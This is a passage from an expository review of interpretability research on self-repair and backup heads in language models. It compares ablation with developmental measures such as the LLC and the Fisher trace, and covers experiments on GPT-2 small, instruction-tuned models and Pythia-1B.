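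A backup head that always responds to the name movers can still look as if it switches on only when they are removed. A head's attention comes from a softmax over scores, so a steady change in a score can produce an uneven change in attention. Suppose a backup head divides its attention between "Mary" and the first token. Mary's score is 3 lower than the first token's when the name movers are active and 1 higher when they are removed, so attention to Mary rises from about 5% to 73%. If the name movers lose only half their strength, Mary's score might be 1 lower, and attention to Mary would be 27%. The head looks almost idle in the intact model, yet it responds to any weakening of the name movers' signal. To tell it apart from a real switch, a researcher has to measure its attention at intermediate signal strengths.

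### Varying the signal instead of deleting it

Ahmad and colleagues took this approach and argue that self-repair is standing compensation. Their main test uses true and false statements instead of names, in instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The model answers "true" or "false", and the score is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

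In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, have a large influence on this score. Giving them the values they take on the partner statement lowers it by 53% to 57%. The researchers use the same two values to define a dose for any setting of a core neuron:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − setting) / (partner's value − normal value)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's normal value and its value on the partner statement. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement, which reverses its signal.

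Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, setting the neuron to 2.5 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 1 is a dose of −1. Zero ablation gives a dose of −1.67, which more than reverses the signal. For the false partner, zero ablation gives a dose of +1.67, which strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set contains as many true statements as false ones. But when the two values are close together, a small difference from the midpoint is a large dose, and some doses reached 5.1 in magnitude.

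The researchers measured a later component's contribution at each dose in four steps.

1. Set the core to the chosen dose.
2. Record the score.
3. Replace the later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core has the same dose on the partner's own scale.
4. Record how far the score falls.

The contribution is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. The proposed law is a straight line:

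E(dose) = own + gamma × dose

E is the contribution, own is its value when the core carries no signal, and gamma describes how strongly the core's signal changes the contribution. The researchers call a component with a negative gamma a counterweight and one with a positive gamma a relay.

With own = 1 and gamma = −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 at dose 0 and +4 at dose −1. Its contribution counts against the right answer while the core works normally and towards it once the core's signal is gone, even though the component's weights and gamma don't change.

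The table compares this component with two others. One also has a gamma of −3 but contributes exactly zero in the intact model. The other is a true switch, which contributes nothing until the dose falls below ¼.

| Dose | Own = 1, gamma = −3 | Own = 3, gamma = −3 | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| +½ | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| −½ | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
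| −1 (signal reversed) | 4 | 6 | 3 |

All three contributions rise by 3 between the intact model and dose 0, so a single deletion that lands at dose 0 does not show whether a component responds gradually or abruptly. Measuring the intact model as well shows that the component with own = 1 was already active, but the other two differ only at the remaining doses.

### Slopes in four models

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that come after the core. Most were single MLP neurons, and 26 were parts of attention heads. For each component, they fitted a line to its contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

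The researchers then measured the contributions at +½ and −½, which they had not used to fit the lines. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model. A sharp switch at the same dose on every statement would have fitted much worse.

One neuron in Gemma shows how large the effect can be. In the intact model, it lowered the score by 1.42 on true statements and 0.72 on false ones. After the researchers reversed the core's signal, it raised the score by 0.47 and 0.61, equal to 17% and 25% of what the reversal had removed. It is hard to call this neuron dormant, since it was already opposing the right answer in the intact model.

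But a reliable slope can be very small. In Llama, all 18 components with reliable slopes were counterweights, and the steepest had a gamma of only −0.032. Reversing the core's signal changed that component's contribution by about 0.06, while the model's score fell by about 2.

The researchers found the same kind of response in versions of these models from before instruction tuning, so the connections seem to form in pretraining. The weights also partly predicted how steep the slopes were. Slopes tended to be steeper when a core neuron's output aligned more closely with the weights through which a later component reads the residual stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This fits a standing connection, but it doesn't exclude a switch, which would also need weights that read the core's signal.

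### The documented backup heads

The test on true and false statements provides little evidence about backup name movers, so Ahmad and colleagues repeated it on IOI in GPT-2 small. This time the core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and each partner sentence swapped the two names. Ten heads that belong to the known circuit or are closely related to it are in layers 10 and 11, where they can read the core's output.

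| Head | Role | Gamma | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Follows the law |
| 11.2 | Documented backup | −0.127 | Follows the law |
| 10.2 | Documented backup | −0.084 | Follows the law |
| 11.6 | Listed as a backup, but not one of the original eight | −0.058 | Follows the law |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Follows the law |
| 11.9 | Documented backup | −0.018 | Follows the law |
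| 10.10 | Documented backup | −0.018 | Follows the law |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | Curved |
| 10.6 | Documented backup | −0.012 | Flat |
| 10.1 | Documented backup | −0.004 | Flat |

Seven of the ten heads follow the law, and all seven are counterweights, but only four are among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues documented. Of the other four backups, 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, and 9.0 and 9.7 cannot read the core's output because they are in the same layer as the core.

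The flat responses would make sense if heads 10.1 and 10.6 work in parallel with the name movers and carry on without them. Both heads behaved like name movers before the original knockout. However, all ten slopes became reliable when the researchers chose the replacement values as they had for the true and false statements, so the status of these two heads depends on how those values are chosen.

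Head 11.10 has a curved response because it reads the core's signal largely through 10.7, which is also responding. When the researchers controlled the dose of 10.7 together with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled. In a related result, *Copy Suppression* found that ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress more, because 10.7 normally lowers a word's logit first and leaves 11.10 less to suppress.

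"Counterweight" is a slightly misleading name for the backups, because a head with a negative gamma may still support the right answer. A negative gamma means that the core's signal reduces the head's contribution. For example, a head with own = 0.3 and gamma = −0.1 contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 at dose 0. Backups that slightly favoured Mary before the knockout could work this way, whereas head 11.2 favoured John. The slopes are good evidence that the name movers already influence these heads in the intact model, but not that all seven heads opposed the right name.

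The backups' slopes are also small. Between the intact model and dose 0, the contributions of the four documented backups that follow the law rise by about 0.25 in total, compared with 0.89 for head 10.7 alone. In the knockout reported in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the direct contributions of all eight backups rose by 1.11. The figures are not strictly comparable, because that experiment removed a third name mover and measured only direct contributions, but the gap is large enough that the law may not account for most of what the backups do after a full knockout.

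### What the dose experiments leave open

The researchers chose components for the true-or-false test whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity. This method would miss a component without such weights, even if it compensated strongly. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore applies to the selected components, not to language models in general. The IOI test avoids this problem because other researchers had already identified nearly all of its heads, but it covers only ten heads on one task.

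The law also holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Beyond a full reversal the response levels off, and the line predicts too large a change. Ordinary ablations often fall outside this range. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation gives the two name movers, and found that 40% of sentence pairs were outside the range for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9.

Even inside the range, a slightly curved line predicted the held-out points better than a straight one. The researchers accept that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't establish its exact shape. Standing compensation requires only that the component respond to partial changes in the signal, so this is not a serious problem for it.

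Averaging is a bigger concern, because each point on a line is a mean over hundreds of prompts. Suppose a component contributes nothing until the dose falls below some threshold, then contributes 3. If the thresholds for different prompts are spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average contribution is a straight line with own = 1.5 and gamma = −1.5. The component is dormant in every intact run, but its average looks like a standing slope. Plotting the responses for individual prompts would show whether this happens. Such a threshold cannot explain components like the Gemma neuron, which already had a clear negative effect in the intact model.

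Rescaling by the final LayerNorm is a less likely explanation. The 4.5% limit mentioned earlier comes from a dose far beyond full reversal, and at dose −1 the share was at most 0.6%. LayerNorm also multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it cannot change an effect from −1.42 to +0.47.

The paper's main argument is that self-repair has a single explanation, a connection that exists before any ablation. Its appendix concedes that some components might have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. The study is a recent preprint from a company laboratory, Lexsi Labs, which plans to release the code with the final version. So far, the paper makes a strong case that some compensation relies on connections that exist before ablation, but a much weaker case that all of it does.

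### Three meanings of "idle"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "idle", which can describe three different results.

| Meaning | Test | What can pass the test without being idle in a stricter sense |
|---|---|---|
| No net effect | Ablate the head alone and measure the change in the output | A main head whose loss the model repairs, or a head whose helpful and harmful effects cancel |
| No direct effect | Measure what the head adds straight to the logits | A head that passes information to later heads |
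| No effect under any removal | Ablate the head after removing every possible combination of other heads | Nothing, for the text tested |

A head with no net effect may still be closely connected to the main heads. The component with own = 3 and gamma = −3 contributes nothing in the intact model only because two influences cancel exactly. Part of an attention head in Llama nearly fit this pattern, with own at about +0.002 and gamma at about −0.002, although effects that small make little difference to the model's output.

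The lack of a direct effect is weaker evidence still, since heads such as the S-inhibition heads matter mainly through other heads.

A head is idle in the strict sense, at least on the text tested, if it has no effect whichever other heads are removed. Proving this for any head is impractical, because in GPT-2 small the other 143 heads can be removed in about 10⁴³ combinations. A researcher can show that a head is not idle by finding one combination that reveals its contribution, but failing to find one only makes idleness more likely.

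No genuine backup head is idle in this strict sense, because it contributes once the heads it backs up are removed. A backup could still be dormant in the intact model. To show that, a researcher would have to weaken the main heads' signal slightly and find that the backup does not respond. On IOI, the results suggest the opposite for backups 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. At a dose of +½, their average contributions fitted the straight lines to within measurement error, so these heads seem to respond well before the name movers' signal has disappeared.

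## What the loss geometry of one head shows when another covers for it

If backup heads respond to partial losses, self-repair can distort a developmental measure even when the measure makes only small changes. The amount of distortion depends on which score a researcher uses and how the repair sets in. Examples with one or two weights let us work out both effects exactly. The first three examples come from Ji and colleagues, and most of the later ones are not in their paper but follow from the same formulas.

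In these examples, a single weight scales each head's contribution. Training has set this weight to 1 unless stated otherwise, and setting it to 0 removes the head. K is the extra loss from moving the weights away from their trained values.

### Two heads with one job

Suppose two heads have weights a and b, and the model's output is a + b. Let u and v be the distances of the weights from 1, and let the extra loss be the square of the change in the output:

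K = (u + v)²

With b fixed, K is u², so the LLC of a alone is ½, and the same holds for b. The LLC of the pair is also ½, because the data constrain only their sum. Adding the two single scores gives 1, which counts one constraint twice. Adding up single-head scores to estimate how much of a model a task occupies will overestimate it in this way.

Neither head covers for the other here, since removing one lowers the output by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2. The second example has real redundancy:

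output = a + b − ab

The output is 1 when both weights are 1. It stays at 1 if either weight is set to 0 and falls to 0 only if both are. The output is 1 − uv, so the extra loss K is u²v². If b stays at its trained value, v is zero, so K is zero whatever a is. The LLC of a alone is therefore 0, and so is the effect of removing it. In this case, a developmental measure of one head has no advantage over ablation, because both give zero for each head even though the output depends entirely on the pair.

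The sufficiency test from activation patching does find these heads, because restoring either one after removing both brings back the full output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a more general construction, in which patching any single component that carries the information is sufficient but removing any one has no effect.

Measuring the two heads jointly also detects them if the measure is the LLC, which is ½. The joint Fisher trace is still zero, because u²v² has no curvature in any direction at the trained weights, so a researcher who moved both heads together but computed only the curvature would still miss them.

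The estimated LLC can be lower than the true value. Ji and colleagues note that estimates approach it very slowly for losses of this shape. With the sampler settings nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the joint estimate is about 0.39, and raising nβ to a million increases it only to 0.44. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, the joint estimate is just 0.06, whereas an ordinary constrained weight with K = u² would give an estimate of 0.48.

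The table compares these pairs with one whose heads affect separate outputs and another whose second head counteracts the first.

| Output | Loss from removing one head | Loss from removing both | LLC of one head | LLC of the pair | Fisher trace of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b separately | 1 | 2 | ½ | 1 | 4 |
| a + b | 1 | 4 | ½ | ½ | 4 |
| a − b | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 4 |
| a + b − ab | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |

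In the second and fourth rows, removing both heads raises the loss by more than the two separate removals combined, but for different reasons. In the second row, the heads push the output the same way and neither compensates for the other. Removing both changes the output by 2, and squaring that change gives 4, while the separate removals add up to only 2. In the fourth row, each head compensates when the other is removed, so the loss rises only when both are removed.

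Measuring the output instead of the loss distinguishes the two cases. Removing a, b or both lowers a + b by 1, 1 and 2 respectively, so the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. The same removals lower a + b − ab by 0, 0 and 1, so the joint effect exceeds the sum. In real models, a joint ablation effect larger than the sum of the single effects is therefore better evidence of redundancy when measured in logits than in loss. The two induction heads discussed earlier, each adding 3 to the correct logit, would look redundant if only the loss were measured.

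Ahmad and colleagues found an effect in logits that resembles the fourth row. In the models with two core neurons, disturbing both sometimes changed the later components' contributions by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone. They attribute the excess to the signal that one core neuron still carries when only the other is disturbed.

### Counting a constraint and measuring its size

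The third example from Ji and colleagues has one weight θ, which contributes sθ to the output, and

K = ½s²(θ − 1)²

The LLC is ½ for every s above zero, but removing the head raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.5 when s is 1 and 0.00005 when s is 0.01.

The same formula describes a head with a backup. Suppose a later head restores a fraction ρ of any shortfall. When the first head's weight is a, the later head adds ρ(1 − a), so the output changes by only (1 − ρ)(a − 1). The extra loss is

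K = ½(1 − ρ)²(a − 1)²

This is the third example with s = 1 − ρ, so the LLC stays at ½ unless the repair is complete. The Fisher trace is the curvature μ = (1 − ρ)², which shrinks as the repair grows.

Estimates of the LLC fall between the two. If T stands for nβ/γ, the formula given earlier for one direction becomes

estimate = ½ × Tμ / (1 + Tμ)

The estimate is close to ½ when Tμ is large, so it counts the direction almost regardless of its exact curvature. As Tμ gets small, the estimate approaches ½Tμ and so measures the curvature. The table uses T = 1,000 and T = 0.15. The second value follows from the settings of George Wang and colleagues (nβ = 30 and γ = 200).

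| Share repaired | Loss from removal | Fisher trace | Estimated LLC, T = 1,000 | Estimated LLC, T = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.065 |
| 70% | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.0067 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.00075 |
| 99% | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.045 | 0.0000075 |

With this kind of repair, the Fisher trace falls by exactly the same factor as the removal effect, so it understates the head's contribution as much as ablation does. At T = 1,000, the estimated LLC hardly changes until the repair is nearly complete. It drops to half its full value only when the backup restores about 97% of the loss.

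At T = 0.15, the LLC loses its resistance to repair for weakly constrained directions. But the curvature of 1 is an arbitrary choice. A direction with a curvature of 1,000 would still count almost fully at this setting, and would continue to count after 70% repair, so the published rLLCs were not necessarily just a form of Fisher trace.

A real head has many directions with very different curvatures, and in Pythia-1B there is no clear gap between the constrained and the free ones. Ji and colleagues computed how the quadratic part of the estimate grows with T, after rescaling each weight by the typical size of the weights around it. The quadratic part was proportional to the Fisher trace up to about T = 10, then grew more slowly but never levelled off. The number of constrained directions therefore depends on how weak a constraint the researcher counts.

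The LLC can also count directions that add nothing to the Fisher trace. In another example from Ji and colleagues, two weights, x and y, start at zero and the loss is (y + x²)². With y fixed at zero, the loss is x⁴, which has zero curvature at the trained value, but the LLC of x is ¼. The LLC of y alone is ½, and so is the LLC of the pair, so the separate LLCs again add up to more than the joint one.

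### One score, two readings

Suppose one head contributes 1 to the output and has a backup that restores 90% of any drop in that contribution, while a weaker head contributes 0.1 and has no backup. Scaling either head's output by a raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × (a − 1)², so removing either one raises it by 0.005. Both heads also have a Fisher trace of 0.01 and an estimated LLC of 0.45 at T = 1,000.

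Defenders of developmental measures can cite the first head as an important component that the LLC detects and ablation understates, while sceptics can cite the second as a head that does little but still gets a nearly full LLC score. Both are right about their own example, but we cannot tell from the score which example a real head resembles.

The two heads have the same extra loss at every setting of their weights. Any measure that depends only on this loss, including ablation when measured by the loss, must therefore give them equal scores, however accurately it is estimated. Telling the heads apart requires information from elsewhere in the model, such as their direct effects, which differ by a factor of ten.

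Measuring the head on different text can also help if the backup covers only some kinds of text. Suppose the first head is useful for both sentences with two names and computer code, but the backup works only on the sentences. The first head's removal effect and Fisher trace would then be a hundred times larger on code, while its estimated LLC at T = 1,000 would rise only from 0.45 to 0.50. The Fisher trace is therefore more useful than the LLC for this comparison, even though repair affects it more on the original sentences.

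### Repair that starts past a threshold

So far the backup has restored the same fraction of the shortfall, whether small or large. Suppose instead that it restores nothing until a falls below 0.5, and 90% of the shortfall after that. Removing the head still raises the loss by only 0.005. But near the trained weight, the extra loss is ½(a − 1)², the same as with no backup.

| Type of repair | Loss from removal | Fisher trace | Estimated LLC, T = 1,000 |
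|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 90% of any loss | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 90%, but only when a is below 0.5 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.50 |

The argument for small changes works in this situation. Even the Fisher trace fully reflects the head's contribution, and a high trace with a low ablation score would suggest that something else takes over when the head is removed. It would not prove this, because a head that training has constrained to keep its output small can have the same scores.

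Several documented backups seem to respond gradually instead, though not necessarily in proportion to how much the main heads are weakened. In the earlier softmax example, halving the name movers' strength produced only about a third of the backup head's full response.

For very small disturbances, the same backup responds at about 26% of the proportional rate. If its contribution follows its attention, and it restores 70% of what is lost when the name movers are removed, it would restore only about 18% of a tiny loss. The main heads' curvature would then be about 0.66 of its value without the backup, compared with 0.09 if the repair were proportional. A real backup could therefore respond to every weakening of the main heads and still leave most of their local curvature intact.

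Local measures can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose a backup can restore any shortfall up to 0.2 but no more, and also cancels small increases. Small changes to the main head's weight then have no effect, so the head's LLC is zero. Removing the head still lowers the output by 0.8 and raises the loss by 0.32, so ablation detects a head that the developmental measure misses.

All of this assumes that the samples stay close to the trained weights. Ji and colleagues checked this for five components of Pythia-1B, and for the whole model, at four stages of training. They ran SGLD with a standard software library's settings, including γ = 100. The weights moved by about three times their typical size, and none of the 48 runs ended where the model's predictions stayed close to the original ones.

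Movement this large would trigger a backup that turns on at a threshold. In the one-weight example, samples with a standard deviation of 3 fall below the threshold of 0.5 about 43% of the time, and the average extra loss across all samples is about half what it would be without the backup. The estimate would include much of the self-repair that small changes were supposed to avoid.

A stronger pull towards the trained weights does not solve the problem. Ji and colleagues calculate that γ would have to be about 700,000 to hold the weights close enough, and at that strength the loss has almost no influence on the samples. They therefore drew random displacements directly and kept only those that preserved the predictions. SGLD estimates can still be informative without this check, but in a model of this size they are weak evidence about the effects of small weight changes.

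### Scoring a group of heads together

If two heads may cover for each other, an obvious step is to vary the weights of both and compare the joint estimate with the two single ones. Ji and colleagues prove that when the loss is exactly quadratic,

joint estimate ≤ sum of the members' estimates

provided the sampler uses the same settings throughout. The two sides are equal when no head's weights interact with another's.

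The example K = (u + v)² shows why. Each weight alone has a curvature of 2. When both can move, the curvature is 4 in the direction where they rise together and 0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The total is 4 either way, but the estimate grows more slowly as curvature increases, so one direction with a curvature of 4 adds less than two with a curvature of 2.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on T.

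| T | Sum of the single estimates | Joint estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0196 | 0.0192 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 50% |

The two weights constrain exactly the same thing in every row, yet the shortfall ranges from 2% to 50%. At low T, the estimate is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace, and the traces of separate heads add up exactly to the trace of the group. A small shortfall may therefore mean only that T was low. This may apply to the 5.8% shortfall that Ji and colleagues report for the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B, because they measured it at T = 10, where the estimates closely followed the trace.

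A large shortfall would not prove redundancy either. The outputs a + b and a − b have the same single and joint estimates at every T, but removing both heads raises the loss by 4 in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second. The shortfall shows that the heads' weights interact, but two heads that cancel each other interact as strongly as two that do the same work.

The inequality also fails when the loss is not quadratic. For a + b − ab, each single estimate is zero but the joint estimate is positive. Complete redundancy can therefore make the joint estimate larger than the sum of the single estimates, while the partial overlap in a + b makes it smaller.

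Most real pairs are probably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose one pair's output is a + b − 0.9ab, so that when one head is removed, the other makes up for 90% of its contribution. Two weak heads that do not cover for each other might instead produce 0.1a + 0.1b. If the extra loss is again the squared change in the output, changing one head by u adds 0.01u² to the loss in either pair.

Moving both heads slightly does not distinguish the pairs, because their joint curvatures are the same in every direction. Their joint LLCs are also both ½. The pairs differ in the term −0.9uv, which is negligible while u and v are small. Removing both heads makes the difference obvious, since it raises the loss by 1.21 in the first pair and 0.04 in the second.

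Ji and colleagues propose two measures of pairwise interaction that go beyond curvature. Their main one, the interaction curvature, excludes any joint change that the heads' separate effects could also produce. The entire interaction in this example is of that kind, so the measure would be zero. It could still detect covering in a language model if the amount of covering varied between contexts. Their second measure, the mixed quartic coefficient, depends on the part of the loss proportional to u²v², so it would be positive for the first pair and zero for the second.

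## Geometry and ablation compared in Pythia-1B

We can work out exactly when a developmental measure and ablation will agree in models with one or two weights, but in a real language model we have to test whether they do. Ji and colleagues describe their experiment on Pythia-1B as the first such test in a pretrained model. They used only interventions to find the components that perform one task, measured the loss geometry of every component throughout training, and compared the results.

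### The bracket task and its circuit

The model reads a string of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ). Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, the model should predict the one that matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The main version has four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack, a list of the unmatched opening brackets with the newest on top. Every quantity in the algorithm has an exact value at each position, so researchers can check whether the model represents it.

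Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting the right closing bracket, which was its most probable next token at 59.5% of the 5,475 scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which would also have been legal at 89% of the positions. When only the four closing brackets were compared, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues zero-ablated each component, then restored components to a damaged model until it recovered 80% of the original logit difference. They used path patching and other standard methods to assign roles to 16 heads and 10 MLPs. The layer 0 components encode the current token, and components in layers 1 to 5 update the stack. Later heads read off the required bracket type, and later MLPs help turn it into a prediction.

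To check this account, they removed the stack-carrying directions from the early components' outputs. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%. The circuit is well supported, and it was found without a developmental measure.

### Measuring the geometry

Ji and colleagues then scored each component in five steps.

1. Move the component's weights slightly in random directions, scaling each movement to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix.
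2. Measure how far the next-token predictions move from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.
3. Accept a movement only if the divergence stays below 0.02, accuracy changes by no more than two percentage points, and a few similar limits hold.
4. Calculate the curvature of the divergence at the trained weights. This gives the Fisher trace and, with a large T, a count of the constrained directions.
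5. Zero-ablate the component on the same strings and measure the divergence again.

The divergence is by definition lowest at the trained weights, so the method does not need George Wang and colleagues' assumption that training has reached a minimum.

The researchers repeated the measurements at all 154 checkpoints that the model's developers released. They used six of these to choose settings and the other 148 for the statistics on training.

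### How well the rankings agreed

At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between the LLC estimates and the zero-ablation effects was 0.64 across all 144 components, 0.51 across the 128 heads, and 0.80 across the 16 MLPs.

However, Ji and colleagues computed these estimates at T = 10, and at that setting the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (0.997). The result is therefore evidence that curvature reflects causal effect, but it provides little evidence about whether the number of constrained directions does too.

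The agreement also depends on how the weight changes are scaled. When Ji and colleagues moved every weight by about the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to its matrix, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.86. Developmental measures evidently require choices, just as ablation requires choosing a replacement output.

On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was −0.18. The agreement on natural text is uncertain, because the test scored only 177 positions and the version with equal absolute movements gave 0.56 over all components. Nobody has identified the circuit for natural text. Still, these results give little support for ranking heads this way on ordinary writing.

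### Changes during training

Ji and colleagues also asked whether a component's Fisher trace and ablation effect change at the same time. For each component, they took the changes in both measures between neighbouring checkpoints, removed the part predicted by the model's overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and computed the rank correlation between the remainders. The median correlation was 0.51, and it was positive for 97% of the components.

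Little of this support for developmental measures appears to be specific to individual components. The Fisher traces of different components rose and fell together, with a median pairwise correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.47 for the ablation effects. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own ablation curve with the median curve for the entire model, the correlation of 0.51 fell only to 0.50. With the curve of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26.

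The Fisher trace therefore shows when the model is changing better than it shows which component is responsible. It does contain some information about individual components, since for 82% of them the trace matched the component's own ablation curve better than it typically matched the other components' curves.

Part of the reason may be that a component's Fisher trace depends on more than its own weights. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from the next one they compared. They attributed 44% of the change in the trace mainly to later layers, 35% to earlier layers, and 21% to the component's own weights. Late in training, the traces rose because the components' inputs had changed, while changes to the components' own weights would typically have lowered them. A rise in a head's trace therefore doesn't necessarily come from changes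 to the head itself.

### Counting constraints

Ji and colleagues counted constrained directions at T = 1,000,000, and this count was more specific to each component than the Fisher trace was. Changes in the count had a median correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect, but only 0.13 with the median curve for the whole model.

But the count's correlation was much weaker for the components that matter most for the task. It was 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit and 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues found a similar gap for heads alone (0.10 inside and 0.48 outside).

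Their explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by having larger effects along directions that the data already constrain. The count barely changes when this happens, as in the earlier example with one weight. The property that protects the count from self-repair also makes it slow to reflect a component's growing importance.

### Gain Fisher

One geometric score tracked ablation almost perfectly. To compute a component's gain Fisher, multiply its output by 1 + g and measure how sharply the divergence curves around g = 0. For small changes,

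divergence ≈ ½ × gain Fisher × g²

Removing the component means setting g to −1. If the gain Fisher is 0.2, reducing the output by 5% has an effect of 0.00025. If the same formula held for full removal, the effect would be 0.1.

During training, the median correlation between gain Fisher and the zero-ablation effect was 0.98 for levels and 0.97 for changes between checkpoints. Inside the circuit, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.80. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for gain Fisher, the ordinary Fisher trace had almost no remaining relationship with the ablation effect (0.02 and 0.07).

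The high correlation between gain Fisher and zero ablation is less surprising than it looks, because both scale a head's output, gain Fisher by a very small amount and zero ablation all the way to zero. Multiplying the output by 1 + g moves the head's weights along one direction, while the Fisher trace adds up the curvature over all 2.1 million of them. Ji and colleagues recommend gain Fisher as a measure that needs no replacement value, but shrinking an output moves it towards zero, as zero ablation does.

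A correlation of 0.97 does not rule out self-repair either. If repair started only past a threshold and undid the same share of the damage at every checkpoint, the two scores would still be perfectly correlated. Comparing the full-removal effect with half the gain Fisher is more useful. A much smaller removal effect would suggest either repair of this kind or a loss that levels off for some other reason. This comparison would still miss proportional repair.

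### The eight heads of layer 0

The most relevant heads in the experiment are the eight in layer 0, which became highly redundant during training and then much less so. The table shows how much the logit difference fell when Ji and colleagues removed them, along with the LLC estimates for the bracket task.

| Training step | Fall from removing all eight | Sum of the eight separate falls | Joint LLC estimate | Sum of the single estimates | Shortfall |
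|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.7% |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.1% |
| 143,000 (final) | 1.56 | 1.33 | 3.90 | 4.14 | 5.8% |

At step 32,000, the intact model's logit difference was 3.55. Removing all eight layer 0 heads together reduced it by almost four fifths. Removing them one at a time raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, and these changes summed to almost zero. Even their absolute values summed to only 0.46. Someone ablating one head at a time would have concluded that layer 0 attention hardly mattered.

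The developmental measure also gave no clear sign that these heads, as a group, were responsible for most of the model's performance. At that checkpoint, their Fisher traces ranged from 0.014 to 0.036, compared with 0.014 to 0.023 for five control heads that Ji and colleagues drew at random from outside the circuit. Two of the layer 0 heads stood out a little.

By the final checkpoint, the sum of the eight traces had more than doubled since step 32,000, even though removing the whole group now did much less damage. The effects of ablating the heads separately had grown over the same period. The traces seem to have tracked the heads' individual effects rather than their joint effect, as expected if both methods overlook redundancy when applied to one head at a time.

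The statistics for the entire training run support the same conclusion, though less strongly than Ji and colleagues' main figures suggest. Changes in the summed Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed single-head effects and 0.03 with changes in the joint effect. But the single-head effects were measured by the divergence and the joint effect by the logit difference. When both are measured by the logit difference, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

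The joint LLC estimates did not identify the redundancy either. The shortfall was largest at the final checkpoint, when the effects of removing the heads separately nearly accounted for the effect of removing them together. At the two earlier checkpoints, the shortfall was too small to distinguish confidently from sampling error. The low T makes this a weak test of joint estimates, but the results give no reason to treat the 5.8% as a measure of backup.

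It is also unclear what the eight heads were duplicating. In a separate test at the final checkpoint, setting all eight outputs to zero lowered the logit difference by 1.78, while replacing each output with its average at that position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the joint effect on these artificial strings therefore came from removing the average output rather than information about the particular brackets. The heads may have been jointly supplying an offset that later components rely on. The averages were a poor substitute on natural text, where they produced a fall of 1.69, compared with 2.28 for zeros.

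These heads share a layer, so none of them can respond when another is removed. This distinguishes them from the backup heads in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 small. Something later in the model must compensate for the loss of one head, perhaps because the heads' combined signal is stronger than later components need. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a main head scores when a downstream head takes over for it.

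Researchers could run that test on the same model. Gupta and colleagues found a backup head in Pythia-1B on sentences about two people, and Ji and colleagues measured every head in the model on brackets. Nobody appears to have computed developmental scores on the text where a known backup head operates.

### Pairs of components

Ji and colleagues also tested whether interaction curvature can detect components that affect each other's importance. They chose 43 pairs from the circuit, including 28 pairs of layer 0 heads, and 43 control pairs matched for component types and distance between layers. For each pair, they compared interaction curvature with the part of the joint ablation effect that separate, purely additive changes to the logits could not produce.

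The median correlation through training was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three independent sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for the controls. The effect is small, but it appeared in every set and remained when Ji and colleagues left out any one component. It concerns the timing of changes within each pair, so it does not show that the score identifies the pairs that interact most. A search for backup heads would need a much stronger relationship.

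### Samplers that move too far

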